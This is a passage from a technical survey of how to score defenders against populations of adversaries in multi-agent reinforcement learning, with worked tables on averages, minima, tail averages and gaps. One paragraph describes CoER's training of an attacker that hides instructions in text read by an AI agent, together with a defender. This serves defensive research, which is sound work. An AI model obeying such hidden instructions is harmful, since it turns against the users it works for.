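In every row, the best agents come from the adversary's own algorithm. If both sides come from the same training runs, a fifth of the pairs in each diagonal cell had trained together, which may explain part of this. Comparing two algorithms against an adversary trained with the third avoids the problem. Against the M3DDPG adversary, ROMAX agents score 0.271 and MADDPG agents 0.225. Against the MADDPG adversary, ROMAX agents score 0.338 and M3DDPG agents 0.248. The first lead is only 1.6 standard errors and the second about three, so the evidence that ROMAX trains better defenders is weaker here than in the pursuit game.

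Averaging over seeds can make one algorithm look uniformly better even when no single policy is. *Options as responses* (2019) trained 120 agents, 30 for each of four architectures, and had them all play one another in a zero-sum game based on rock-paper-scissors. The OPRE architecture ranked first in the table of averages, but no individual OPRE agent was dominant, since most beat some of the others and lost to the rest.

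### Comparisons that change both policies

In the ROMAX pursuit table, moving from the top-left cell to the bottom-right prey cell replaces MADDPG with ROMAX on both sides. The prey's reward rises by only 0.073, from −0.550 to −0.477. Someone who saw only these two cells might conclude that ROMAX hardly improves the prey.

The other two corners of the table show that the benefit of the better prey depends on which predators they face. Against the MADDPG predators, replacing the prey raises the reward by 0.144, to −0.406, and switching to the ROMAX predators then lowers it by 0.071. In the opposite order, switching to the ROMAX predators lowers the MADDPG prey's reward by 0.543, and replacing the prey then raises it by 0.616. Neither the 0.144 nor the 0.616 can be calculated from the two diagonal cells alone.

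The comparison that Lowe and colleagues highlighted in their MADDPG table has the same fault, as does any comparison of early and late rewards in a run where both sides are learning.

*CoER* (2026) reports a training run of this kind. It trains an attacker, which hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, together with a defender against such attacks. During the run, the attacker's average reward rose from 0.192 to 0.259 and the defender's fell from 0.302 to 0.186. The defender was still ahead of its earlier versions, as shown by matches that paired a current policy with an older opponent. In the last third of the run, current attackers succeeded 4.33 percentage points more often against older defenders than against the current one. The attacker was ahead of its earlier versions by 7.62 points. *CoER* warns against reading these differences as causal, because the tasks also changed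 during the run.

Scores from separate tests are also hard to compare. In a computer-security experiment in *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested their defender against an attacker from a separate training run, while their baseline's score came from the standard test set. They decline to subtract one score from the other because the two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty. They say a valid margin requires testing every method on the same frozen set of attacks.

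### Separating general strength from particular opponents

The value of the ROMAX prey depended on the predators because a score contains more than the strength of the two sides. Subtracting row and column means separates the parts. Let R(i) be the mean of row i, C(j) the mean of column j, and m the mean of the whole table. Then

M(i, j) = m + [R(i) − m] + [C(j) − m] + I(i, j)

where the interaction I(i, j) is whatever remains:

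I(i, j) = M(i, j) − R(i) − C(j) + m

The first bracket is the row effect, which is how much better defender i does than the average defender over all the adversaries in the table. The second is the column effect, which is positive for an adversary that is easier than average. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) splits payoff tables in the same way. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) apply the split to agents and test tasks in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. They call the row effect an agent's average skill and the column effect, with its sign reversed, a task's average difficulty. If every interaction is zero, each score is the overall mean plus skill minus difficulty, so the defenders rank in the same order, with the same gaps between their scores, in every column.

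The invented escape rates from the first section make a small example. Prey A escaped 90% of the time from the chasing team and 30% from the ambushing team, and prey B 55% and 50%. The overall mean is 56.25, and the other parts are:

| | Interaction with chasing team | Interaction with ambushing team | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey A | +13.75 | −13.75 | +3.75 |
| Prey B | −13.75 | +13.75 | −3.75 |
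| Column effect | +16.25 | −16.25 | |

Adding the parts for prey A against the chasing team gives 56.25 + 3.75 + 16.25 + 13.75 = 90. On average across the two teams, prey A scores 7.5 points higher than prey B. The interaction adds 27.5 points to that lead against the chasing team, so A leads by 35, and subtracts 27.5 points against the ambushing team, so A trails by 20. Which prey is better depends on the opponents because the interaction changes the lead by more than A's average lead.

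The same subtraction works on the nine prey rewards in the ROMAX pursuit table. Differences between the prey account for 48% of the variation (measured by sums of squares), differences between the predators for 40%, and the interaction for 12%. The interaction for ROMAX prey is −0.149 against MADDPG predators and +0.129 against ROMAX predators.

The ROMAX prey do not necessarily specialise in escaping from ROMAX predators, because the three kinds of prey finish in the same order in every row and only the gaps between their scores change. MADDPG predators are weak, so all three kinds do fairly well against them, with scores that differ by at most 0.144. Against ROMAX predators, the range is 0.616. Interactions can therefore arise because strong opponents spread the scores out more. Win rates have a related problem, since they bunch together near 0 and 100%. When agents play one another, Balduzzi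 and colleagues first convert each win probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the differences at both ends.

Noise also produces interactions. Pahwa and colleagues played saved versions of their attackers and defenders against one another, with 120 attempts per cell, and found that the variance of the interactions was six times what chance alone would produce. The strengths of the two sides therefore do not fully explain their results. For the ROMAX prey, the same calculation with the printed cell errors gives a ratio of about eight. In a table that averages over seeds, the noise estimate has to include the differences between seeds, or the ratio will be too high.

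Counting the pairs of rows that cross, meaning pairs where neither policy dominates the other, is a poor substitute for this test. Pahwa and colleagues found that when cells are noisy, almost any two rows cross somewhere. About 14 of the 15 pairs of rows crossed in random rearrangements of their results, and about as many crossed in the real matrix.

### A defender whose score barely changes

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, converted neural-network policies into small decision trees that people can inspect. Their method, MAVIPER, builds the trees for a whole team together. They compared it with three others: IVIPER, which builds each tree separately, plain imitation of the network, and fitted Q-iteration, which learns a tree from estimated returns. The original MADDPG networks also took part. The game was a version of physical deception, with adversaries in the rows. In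 each cell, the first number is the percentage of episodes in which the adversary succeeded, and the second is the percentage in which the defenders did:

| Adversary | MAVIPER defenders | IVIPER defenders | Imitation defenders | Fitted Q defenders | MADDPG defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER | 42 / 76 | 45 / 33 | 45 / 23 | 37 / 1 | 40 / 93 |
| IVIPER | 39 / 78 | 45 / 32 | 40 / 23 | 38 / 0 | 43 / 92 |
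| Imitation | 40 / 79 | 42 / 34 | 46 / 26 | 38 / 1 | 46 / 92 |
| Fitted Q | 7 / 77 | 6 / 33 | 7 / 19 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 79 |
| MADDPG | 71 / 76 | 77 / 32 | 77 / 26 | 58 / 0 | 62 / 90 |

The second numbers along any row compare defenders against the same adversary. In every row, MAVIPER defenders lead the other trees by at least 43 points, and the MADDPG networks outperform all the trees. The first column of results shows how the MAVIPER defenders do against each adversary. They succeed in 76 to 79% of episodes throughout, which looks like very strong robustness.

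The adversaries' success rate against the same defenders, however, ranges from 7% to 71%. Both sides can succeed in the same episode, because the defenders succeed if they cover both landmarks at once and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the true target at any point. Against the MADDPG adversary the two success rates add up to 147%, so both sides must have succeeded in at least 47% of episodes. The defenders' rate hardly changes because it measures whether they reach their positions, and the adversary apparently has little influence on that.

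If the aim is to keep the adversary away from the target, the first numbers matter, and lower is better for the defenders. By that measure, the fitted Q-iteration defenders do best in four of the five rows, although they almost never cover both landmarks. An adversary that picked a landmark at random would be right about half the time. Milani and colleagues suggest that the MADDPG adversary does better by learning something from the defenders' behaviour. Perhaps defenders that stay away from the landmarks give it fewer clues. The steady 76 to 79% therefore shows that the MAVIPER defenders coordinate reliably, but it is weak evidence that they protect the target.

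Reward is a third possible measure. Milani and colleagues tested one defender at a time, while its teammate and opponent kept their original networks. With the largest trees, plain imitation had the highest defender reward, while MAVIPER had the highest success rate. Milani and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the reward depends partly on how well the adversary performs.

### The gap to the column's best

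A low entry can mean a weak defender or a hard adversary. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) makes this point about security games: when one type of attacker limits every defender to a low payoff, it is unfair to mark a policy down for scoring low against that type. A simple correction is to subtract each entry from the best in its column:

G(i, j) = [largest entry in column j] − M(i, j)

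A defender's gap against adversary j is how much someone would gain against j by switching to the best defender in the table. The gap is zero for the best defender and positive for the others.

Milani and colleagues also ran a predator-prey test, with two predators and two prey, and counted touches per episode. The predators are in the rows and fewer touches are better for the prey, so the gap here is the entry minus the smallest entry in its row. For MAVIPER prey it comes to:

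| Predators | Touches on MAVIPER prey | Fewest touches on any prey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER | 2.28 | 1.37 | 0.91 |
| IVIPER | 1.95 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Imitation | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fitted Q | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| MADDPG | 2.78 | 2.54 | 0.24 |

The MADDPG predators touch the MAVIPER prey more often than any other predators do, but they touch even the best prey nearly as often. The gap between the MAVIPER prey and the best prey is largest against the IVIPER predators, which touch the best prey less than half as often. The MAVIPER prey therefore have the most demonstrated room for improvement against the IVIPER predators.

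The correction does not change how defenders rank by average. It replaces each score with its distance from a number fixed for that column, so the defender with the highest average score also has the smallest average gap. But it can change which adversary counts as a defender's worst, as it does for the MAVIPER prey.

Some researchers divide instead of subtracting. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), for example, divides a strategy's average payoff against an opponent by the highest average payoff any strategy gets against that opponent. This puts opponents with large and small payoffs on one scale, but it requires positive payoffs. Against ROMAX predators, the best prey reward is −0.477 and the worst is −1.093, so the worst prey would get a higher ratio (2.29) than the best (1).

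Both versions depend on which other defenders are in the table. In the MAVIPER pursuit test, the MADDPG prey have the fewest touches in every row. Without them, the MAVIPER prey would be the best against three of the five predator teams, and their largest gap would fall from 1.07 to 0.28, even though their policy would be the same.

A small gap may therefore mean only that the other defenders are poor. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) examines a closely related measure, regret, which is how much a player could gain by switching strategy while the opponents keep theirs. Regret measured over the strategies in a table can never exceed true regret, which is measured over all possible strategies, but the difference between the two may vary by method. In games small enough to compute the true best response, fictitious play had higher true regret than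 the other methods but lower regret within the table.

One remedy is to compare against more policies. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) adds a fixed set of outside policies to the comparison and counts negative regret as zero, since all the alternatives may be worse than the policy under test. *JaxAHT* trains a new policy for each test teammate, then uses the resulting matrix to refine its estimate of the best return possible with that teammate.

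In very small games, it is possible to compute the best possible score against a fixed opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates this maximum exactly for each fixed opponent in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, and reports its agent's winnings as a fraction of it. Adding more defenders to the matrix doesn't change the gap between an agent's score and the exact maximum.

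## Turning a row into a score: average, minimum and tail

A row of the matrix holds one result per adversary, and a ranking of defenders needs one number per row. The choice of that number can decide the ranking. In an invented table with ten adversaries, defender A scores 10 against nine of them and −20 against the tenth, while defender B scores 6 against all ten. Let N be the number of adversaries, w(j) the probability of meeting adversary j, and q that probability for the tenth adversary. G(i, j) is the gap to the column's best, as before. Six summaries of the two rows give these scores:

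| Summary | Formula for defender i | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mean | Σⱼ M(i, j) / N | How well does it do if all adversaries are equally likely? | 7 | 6 |
| Weighted mean | Σⱼ w(j) M(i, j) | How well does it do if adversary j appears with probability w(j)? | 10 − 30q | 6 |
| Minimum | minⱼ M(i, j) | What is its worst result against any adversary in the table? | −20 | 6 |
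| 20% quantile | Smallest result x such that at least 20% of results are x or lower | What level does it reach against at least 80% of adversaries? | 10 | 6 |
| Tail average (CVaR), worst 20% | Mean of the lowest 0.2N results | How well does it do against its hardest fifth of adversaries? | −5 | 6 |
| Largest gap | maxⱼ G(i, j) | How much could switching to another defender in the table gain? | 26 | 4 |

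Lower is better for the largest gap. Defender A scores better on the uniform mean and the quantile, and defender B scores better on the minimum, the tail average and the largest gap.

The weighted mean is higher for A as long as q is below 2/15, or about 13%. The uniform mean sets q to 10%, so a small change in the assumed mix of opponents would reverse the ranking. Weights can come from records of past opponents, expert judgement, or an equilibrium of the matrix itself. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, points out that training on a uniform distribution over partners optimizes performance for that distribution only.

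The quantile does not reflect how bad the results below it are. A's 20% quantile is its second-lowest result, which would still be 10 if A had lost 2,000 points against the tenth adversary instead of 20.

### Computing the tail average

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is a defender's mean score against the fraction α of adversaries it does worst against. It equals the overall mean at α = 100% and the minimum when α is small enough. Defender A's tail average is −20 up to α = 10% and 10 − 3/α after that. It reaches B's score of 6 at α = 75%, so B ranks first for every smaller α.

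*Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works with costs, where high values are bad, and defines CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the quantile. In a short list with ties, this kind of definition can include far too many results in the average. A's 20% quantile is 10, and all ten of its results are 10 or lower, so all ten are averaged, giving 7 instead of −5. Sorting the results and averaging exactly the lowest two avoids the error.

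The same paper gives a second definition, which handles ties correctly. It defines CVaR as the worst expected score that can result from changing the adversaries' probabilities, if no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 20% the factor is five, so the tenth adversary's probability can rise from 10% to 50%. A's expected score is then 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5. This definition also works when the adversaries have unequal weights.

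A tail can consist of adversaries or episodes. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (2022) applies CVaR to uncertainty about which types of player will meet, so its tail contains the worst combinations of types. *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies CVaR to the costs agents accumulate over time. If a defender fails badly in 5% of its episodes against every adversary, no column stands out as weak, so a tail average over the cell averages would miss those failures.

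### When the minimum and the largest gap disagree

Ranking defenders by average gap gives the same order as ranking them by average score, and *ROTATE* (2025) shows that this holds for any fixed distribution over a fixed set of teammates. Only ranking by the largest gap can change the order.

The largest gap differs from the minimum when some adversary is too strong for every defender. Suppose an eleventh adversary holds A to −30 and B to −31. A now ranks first by the minimum because of a one-point difference against an adversary that neither can handle. The largest gaps are still 26 for A and 4 for B, so B still ranks first by that measure.

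Villin and colleagues recommend the minimum when results below some level must never happen, and give casualties in surgery as an example. They recommend the largest regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. They measure regret against the best possible policy rather than the best row in a table.

### The ROMAX defenders by four scores

In the physical deception game from the ROMAX experiments, the defending agents' totals over the three adversaries are close, but other summaries of the same nine cells separate them:

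| Agents | Total | Minimum | Total without own algorithm's adversary | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.835 | 0.128 | 0.353 | 0.242 |
| M3DDPG | 0.848 | 0.133 | 0.381 | 0.234 |
| ROMAX | 0.892 | 0.271 | 0.609 | 0.196 |

If the cells' errors are independent, ROMAX's lead over M3DDPG is only 1.1 standard errors on the total, but five on the minimum. On the total, the MADDPG and M3DDPG agents make up for their poor results against the ROMAX adversary with high scores against adversaries from their own algorithm. Those high scores don't affect the minimum, which is each agent's worst result.

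Sun and colleagues write that they test each policy against those of the other algorithms, but their totals include the same-algorithm cells. Removing these cells raises ROMAX's lead over M3DDPG from 0.044 to 0.228. That larger lead is misleading, because each kind of agent now faces a different pair of adversaries, and only the ROMAX agents avoid the ROMAX adversary, which is the hardest of the three on average.

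The minimum could have a milder version of this problem. ROMAX agents score 0.283 against the ROMAX adversary, but five of the 25 pairs of seeds behind that score may have trained together. The standard error is only 0.003, so those five pairs can have scored at most about 0.12 higher than the others, which puts the others' average at 0.26 or above. Even at 0.26, the ROMAX agents' minimum would be almost twice that of the other two.

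In the pursuit game, M3DDPG predators have a much higher total than MADDPG predators but a lower minimum (−0.043 against −0.017). The difference of 0.026 between the minima is smaller than its standard error of 0.033, so these results don't show which predators have the better worst case.

### Why the lowest measured cell is too low

Every cell contains some measurement error, and taking the minimum favours cells whose error is negative. Suppose a defender has the same true score against 20 adversaries, and each cell has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest measured score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.09, below the true score.

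The downward bias in the minimum grows with the number of adversaries, from about 0.04 with three to 0.13 with 100. A defender that faced 100 adversaries tends to have a lower minimum than one that faced 20, even if the extra 80 are no more dangerous.

The bias also depends on how much the true scores in the row differ. Defender B has ten equal true scores, so its measured minimum would be about 1.5 standard errors too low. Defender A's would have almost no bias, because its −20 remains the lowest result when errors are only a point or two. The bias therefore penalizes consistent defenders, which the minimum is supposed to reward.

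Tail averages are also biased, but less than the minimum. With 20 equal adversaries, the average of the lowest four cells is about 0.07 too low. The largest gap tends to be too high, both because the best entry in a column often has an upward error and because taking the largest of several noisy gaps favors those that noise has inflated. For the ROMAX agents, with three adversaries and standard errors of about 0.02, the bias of the minimum is no more than about 0.02, far less than their lead.

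The remedy is to pick the worst adversary using half of the episodes and score the defender against it using the other half. Errors in the second half had no influence on the choice, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the result against the chosen adversary. That adversary may not be the true worst, so the score slightly overestimates the true minimum on average. Using half the episodes also raises the standard error, from 0.05 to 0.071 in the example. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores recovers some of this precision.

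If a column stands for an algorithm with several seeds, the halves should contain different seeds. Otherwise an unusually strong adversary seed would affect both the choice and the final score.

### A benchmark that combines the average and the minimum

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, score players on both criteria at once. Their population is 43 programs, some deliberately weak, from two competitions held around 2000. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and a player's score is the number of throws it wins minus the number it loses.

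A player's population return is its average result against the 43 programs, which is the uniform mean of its row. Its within-population exploitability is the most that any of them wins from it. Because the game is zero-sum, this is the row's minimum with the sign reversed. The combined score subtracts exploitability from return, so it equals the mean plus the minimum. The table shows some of the original programs, three learning agents and two fixed strategies:

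| Player | Return | Exploitability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (program) | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocainebot (program) | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL (learning agent) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Biopic (program) | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Contextual regret matching (learning agent) | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
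| Phasenbott (program) | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1000.00 | −1610.20 |

Random play shows most clearly why the minimum should not be used alone. No opponent can beat it on average, so no player can have a better true worst case. But it never profits from an opponent's mistakes, even against a program that always plays rock. Greenberg, by contrast, wins 288 points in an average match and loses fewer than four to its most dangerous opponent.

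Among the ten programs with the best combined scores, Phasenbott ranks third by return but seventh by combined score. Its seventh place depends on weighting return and exploitability equally. If exploitability had less than about 0.48 times the weight of return, Phasenbott would rank above Biopic. Lanctot and colleagues use equal weights because both quantities are in the same units, and they say that other uses may call for different weights.

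Agents that learned by playing copies of themselves mostly did badly. Lanctot and colleagues give 8.10 as the best combined score among their first set of such agents, but this appears to be a sign error. The agent's return was −0.52 and its exploitability was 8.62, so its score should be −9.14. Contextual regret matching, which adjusts its play to the recent throws, was the best of the agents trained without the population. The language model, which had no training on the game, predicted the opponent's next throw from the match history and played the throw that beats it.

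PopRL came closest to the two leading programs, but it trained against another copy of itself and the same 43 programs used to score it. A related experiment suggests how much training against the scoring programs helps: an agent trained against the whole population reached a return of about 220, while agents trained against 33 of the programs averaged only 120 to 130 against the other ten.

The exploitability figures are also too low for many programs, because a stronger attacker may exist outside the population. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program and recorded the most that any of them won. That maximum averaged 420.3 points, compared with 316.1 for the strongest opponent in the population.

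Random play shows the opposite error. Its true exploitability is zero, but its measured value is 9.31. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this partly to taking a maximum over noisy estimates. The result of a single match against a random player has a standard deviation of about 26 points. They averaged over the last 50 evaluations, and if each was one match, the standard error against each program is 3.7 points. The highest of 43 such averages would be about 8 by chance alone. With 1,000 matches per opponent, the random program in the original population has a measured exploitability of only 1.2.

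### How much the worst adversary should count

A weighted mean assumes that the opponents' probabilities stay the same whichever defender is in use. This is reasonable for a car meeting other drivers, but much less reasonable for an opponent that can study the defender and choose its attack. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag game in which the team guarding the flag knows where it is and the searching team doesn't. The searchers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible location, such as 60%, 10% and 30% for three locations. If the real probabilities shift to 0%, 5% and 95%, a search plan tuned to the prior may do badly, but its average score under the prior stays the same.

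The minimum of a defender's row gives a guarantee, because no set of weights can bring the defender's weighted mean below it. Villin and colleagues argue similarly that an agent trained for one distribution of partners has a guarantee only for that distribution, while an agent trained to maximize its worst-case return has a lower bound on its return for every mixture of the partners in its training set.

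Averages can also hide rare catastrophic failures. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compared five agents controlling simulated robots while attackers distorted their sensor readings. These were single-agent tests, but each agent still had a row of results against many attackers. The agent with the best mean and median failed catastrophically under some attacks, while another agent had no such failures.

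The minimum can be too strict, and Andam and colleagues recommend reporting tail averages at several levels. On a simulated two-legged walker, their method's lowest score over all attacks was 2,155, while a rival method called SA-Reg fell to 401. Their method has the higher tail average up to about the worst 2% of attacks, but SA-Reg has the higher average from there up to 10%, the widest tail they plot. A user who can tolerate an occasional fall might reasonably choose SA-Reg. Each score is also an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest quarter of the returns, so a failure that an attack causes in one episode out of ten could have no effect on even the minimum.

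Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, object to preparing only for the worst case. They study teams in which an attacker has taken over one member. The attacker may have some goal other than hurting the team as much as possible, or the member may simply be faulty, and a policy built for the worst case can be far from the best response to either. They therefore put a prior over adversary types and measure a policy by its Bayesian regret:

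R(π) = Σⱼ w(j) × [best possible result against type j − result of π against type j]

This Bayesian score is a weighted average of gaps, so it ranks a fixed list of defenders in the same order as the weighted mean. The score is reliable only if its prior is accurate.

Real adversaries have no natural list of types, so Kazari and Dán group them by severity, meaning how far an attack lowers the result of a reference team. Their method, BATPAL, trains one team against the worst adversary in each severity group, and its agents estimate during play which kind they are facing. Assuming that agents can see the full state, Kazari and Dán prove a limit on the regret of a policy optimized against the worst attack in one group when it faces any other attack in that group. With four groups, the limit for the mildest group is a quarter of the range between no attack and the worst attack, compared with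 the whole range when there is only one group.

They compared BATPAL with three earlier methods on ten attacks. Four of the attacks came from BATPAL's own training, three from the training of the earlier methods, and three were new to all the teams. The scores below summarize the teams' win rates in one StarCraft battle scenario. The gap is measured to a defender that knows the type of attack and has trained against it:

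| Team | Mean | Average of worst two | Minimum | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 0.881 | 0.800 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| RAP | 0.817 | 0.760 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.765 | 0.555 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.748 | 0.615 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

BATPAL leads on every measure. Its lead doesn't depend on the attacks it trained against, since it averages 0.89 on the other six. Third place depends on the summary used. Gen-Maxmin has a slightly higher mean than EIR-MAPPO, but EIR-MAPPO does better on the three measures that concentrate on bad results.

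Gen-Maxmin wins 92% of its games against the adversary from its own training and 49% against the adversary from RAP's training. Kazari and Dán argue that adversarial training often finds only a locally worst attack, so the team may lack the protection it was trained for. This is a good reason to distrust worst-case training, but not to reject the minimum as a score, since the minimum is the summary that reveals the 49%.

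Aggarwal and How propose a compromise between trusting the prior completely and ignoring it. They set a threshold δ. If a group of types has a total prior probability of δ or less, its new total must also be δ or less, but the probabilities can otherwise change freely. A policy's score is its largest expected regret under any distribution that meets this condition. In one of their examples, five types have prior probabilities of 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%, and δ is 12%. The last two types can have at most 12% each, but the third can rise from 15% to 100%.

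In the ten-adversary example, suppose the tenth adversary has a prior probability of 1%, the other nine have 11% each, and δ is 5%. Defender A's only gap is 26 points, against the tenth adversary. That adversary's probability can't exceed 5%, so A's largest expected gap is 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 points. Defender B has a gap of 4 points against each of the other nine, which together can take up all the probability, so its largest expected gap is 4 points. A now ranks first, although its largest gap without the cap is 26 points.

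The compromise works only if rare types stay rare. Aggarwal and How justify this assumption for capture-the-flag by noting that terrain and other physical constraints limit where a flag can be. An attack that anyone can copy once it is known has no such limit, so its low prior probability is a poor reason to cap its weight.

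## How the choice of adversaries changes the verdict

Any summary of a row, such as its average or minimum, covers only the adversaries in the matrix's columns. Adding or removing an adversary can change which defender comes out ahead, as it does in the predator-prey test by Milani and colleagues. Four of their methods produce small decision trees, and the fifth, MADDPG, produces neural networks. The table below gives touches per episode, with prey in the rows, so lower is better for the prey. It omits the MADDPG prey, which do best against every predator team.

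| Prey | MAVIPER predators | IVIPER predators | Imitation predators | Fitted Q predators | Average of these four | MADDPG predators | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER | 2.28 | 1.95 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.50 | 2.78 | 1.76 |
| IVIPER | 3.49 | 2.46 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 3.36 | 2.16 |
| Imitation | 2.41 | 2.17 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 1.50 | 5.82 | 2.36 |
| Fitted Q | 3.01 | 2.44 | 1.40 | 0.18 | 1.76 | 4.98 | 2.40 |

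The MAVIPER and imitation prey tie at an average of 1.50 touches against the four tree predator teams, but the MADDPG predators touch the MAVIPER prey 2.78 times and the imitation prey 5.82 times. Over all five teams, the MAVIPER prey average 0.61 fewer touches than the imitation prey, and nearly all of that difference comes from the MADDPG predators. Adding the MADDPG predators also moves the IVIPER prey from last place to second. The IVIPER prey overtake the imitation prey once the MADDPG predators make up more than about 13% of the average, and equal weighting gives them 20%.

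Milani and colleagues describe the imitation prey as robust, which they attribute to prey needing little coordination, so that copying a single expert works well. That fits the results against the tree predators but not the 5.82. The imitation prey probably did poorly there because they learned only from recordings of the MADDPG networks playing one another. When a small tree makes a mistake, it reaches positions that the recordings don't contain, and strong predators can take advantage. MAVIPER and IVIPER let the trees play during training and look up what the network would have done in the positions they reach.

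The MADDPG predators played in those recordings, so the imitation prey's failure can't be explained by an unfamiliar opponent. Those predators appear to come from a single training run, whereas each tree method has ten seeds. The MADDPG column, which decides the ranking, therefore provides the least information about how adversaries vary between runs.

A simple way to check for this dependence is to recompute the ranking with each column left out in turn. With any one of the tree predators left out, the MAVIPER prey still come first and the IVIPER prey second. Only removing the MADDPG predators changes the order at the top. The check needs no new matches, but it can't show how an adversary outside the table would change the ranking.

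### Where adversaries come from

Researchers have six main sources of adversaries, and each leaves a different gap:

| Source | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted rules | Known behaviour that other teams can reproduce exactly | Anything the programmer did not think of |
| Other algorithms | Strategies that the defender's own algorithm rarely finds | Strategies that none of the algorithms finds, for example because they share a reward |
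| Other seeds of one algorithm | The variation between training runs | Behaviour that the algorithm seldom or never learns |
| Earlier checkpoints (saved versions from during training) | Weaker and half-learned strategies at no extra training cost | Strategies outside the path that one run took |
| Policies trained to be diverse | More kinds of behaviour | Differences that the measure of diversity does not count |
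| Policies trained against a different defender | Strong play that does not depend on this defender's habits | Weaknesses that only this defender has |

A long list of adversaries can still have little variety. POSGGym's *Predator Prey*, a pursuit environment with ready-made policies, offers three scripted predators and, for one version of the game, eight predators that learned by self-play with the same algorithm. Two of the scripted predators differ only in how they explore when they see nobody, with one wandering at random and the other following a clockwise spiral. A prey tested against all 11 would have 11 columns in its row of the matrix but might face only two or three kinds of opponent, and near-duplicates would count several times in its average.

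A defender can also score lower against an adversary from a new source because that adversary is stronger than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that the defender had overfitted. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained defenders of a simulated computer network against three simple attackers, one that picked its next step at random and two that searched the network breadth-first and depth-first. The defenders' returns fell sharply against a new attacker trained by reinforcement learning, though not against these defenders. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the learned attacker prefers routes through software vulnerabilities, which take less time and trigger fewer alerts, while the search attackers use all routes about equally.

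One defender in this test was a hand-written rule that shuts down any part of the network where it detects an attack. Its return also fell, though it was never trained against any attacker, so at least part of the drop must come from the learned attacker's strength. To measure how much comes from overfitting, one has to compare the trained defenders' drop in return with that of an untrained defender like this one. The learned attacker lowered the scores, but the defender trained with false and missed alerts still had the highest average return of the group.

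### Scripted attackers and new capabilities

A more basic limit of a scripted adversary is that it can only use the actions its programmer wrote into it. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) shows what happens when attackers gain new actions. It uses CAGE Challenge Scenario 2, a benchmark in which a defender protects a simulated company network and an attacker tries to disrupt its most important server. The benchmark has two scripted attackers. BLine heads straight for the server, while Meander takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

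Potteiger and colleagues gave attackers two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic. The other is a stealthy way of breaking in, which the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They then tested KEEP, a strong existing defender, against the scripted attackers and against attackers that had learned to use the new actions. Each score is the defender's average reward over 1,000 episodes, and the last column gives the share of time steps in which the learned attacker disrupted the server:

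| New actions | BLine | Meander | Learned attacker | Server disrupted by learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.9 | −16.8 | −42.1 | 0% |
| Flooding | −14.9 | −16.8 | −392.4 | 43% |
| Stealth | −14.9 | −16.8 | −757.5 | 71% |
| Both | −14.9 | −16.8 | −894.1 | 63% |

The scripted columns are constant because BLine and Meander never use the new actions. Their four rows repeat the same matches and contain no information about the new threat. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that KEEP copes equally well in all four scenarios.

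Even without new actions, learned attackers reveal a difference between two defenders that the scripted attackers don't. KEEP and CardiffUni, the defender that won the benchmark's competition, both prevent the scripted attackers, BLine and Meander, from ever disrupting the server. Learned attackers disrupt it 66% of the time against CardiffUni and never against KEEP. CardiffUni contains one policy for each scripted attacker and a rule that guesses which one it is facing, so it may lack a suitable policy when the attacker is neither. Potteiger and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defender, so the two results come from different attackers.

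The reward used to train an attacker can also change the verdict. Potteiger and colleagues trained some attackers with the benchmark's original reward and others with a reward for each stage of an attack, such as flooding three machines or breaking into the next part of the network. When flooding was the only new action, the attackers trained on the original reward never disrupted the server that KEEP was defending, while the best attacker trained on the staged reward disrupted it 43% of the time. A researcher who had tried only the original reward might have concluded that flooding was harmless.

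### Thousands of attackers from three methods

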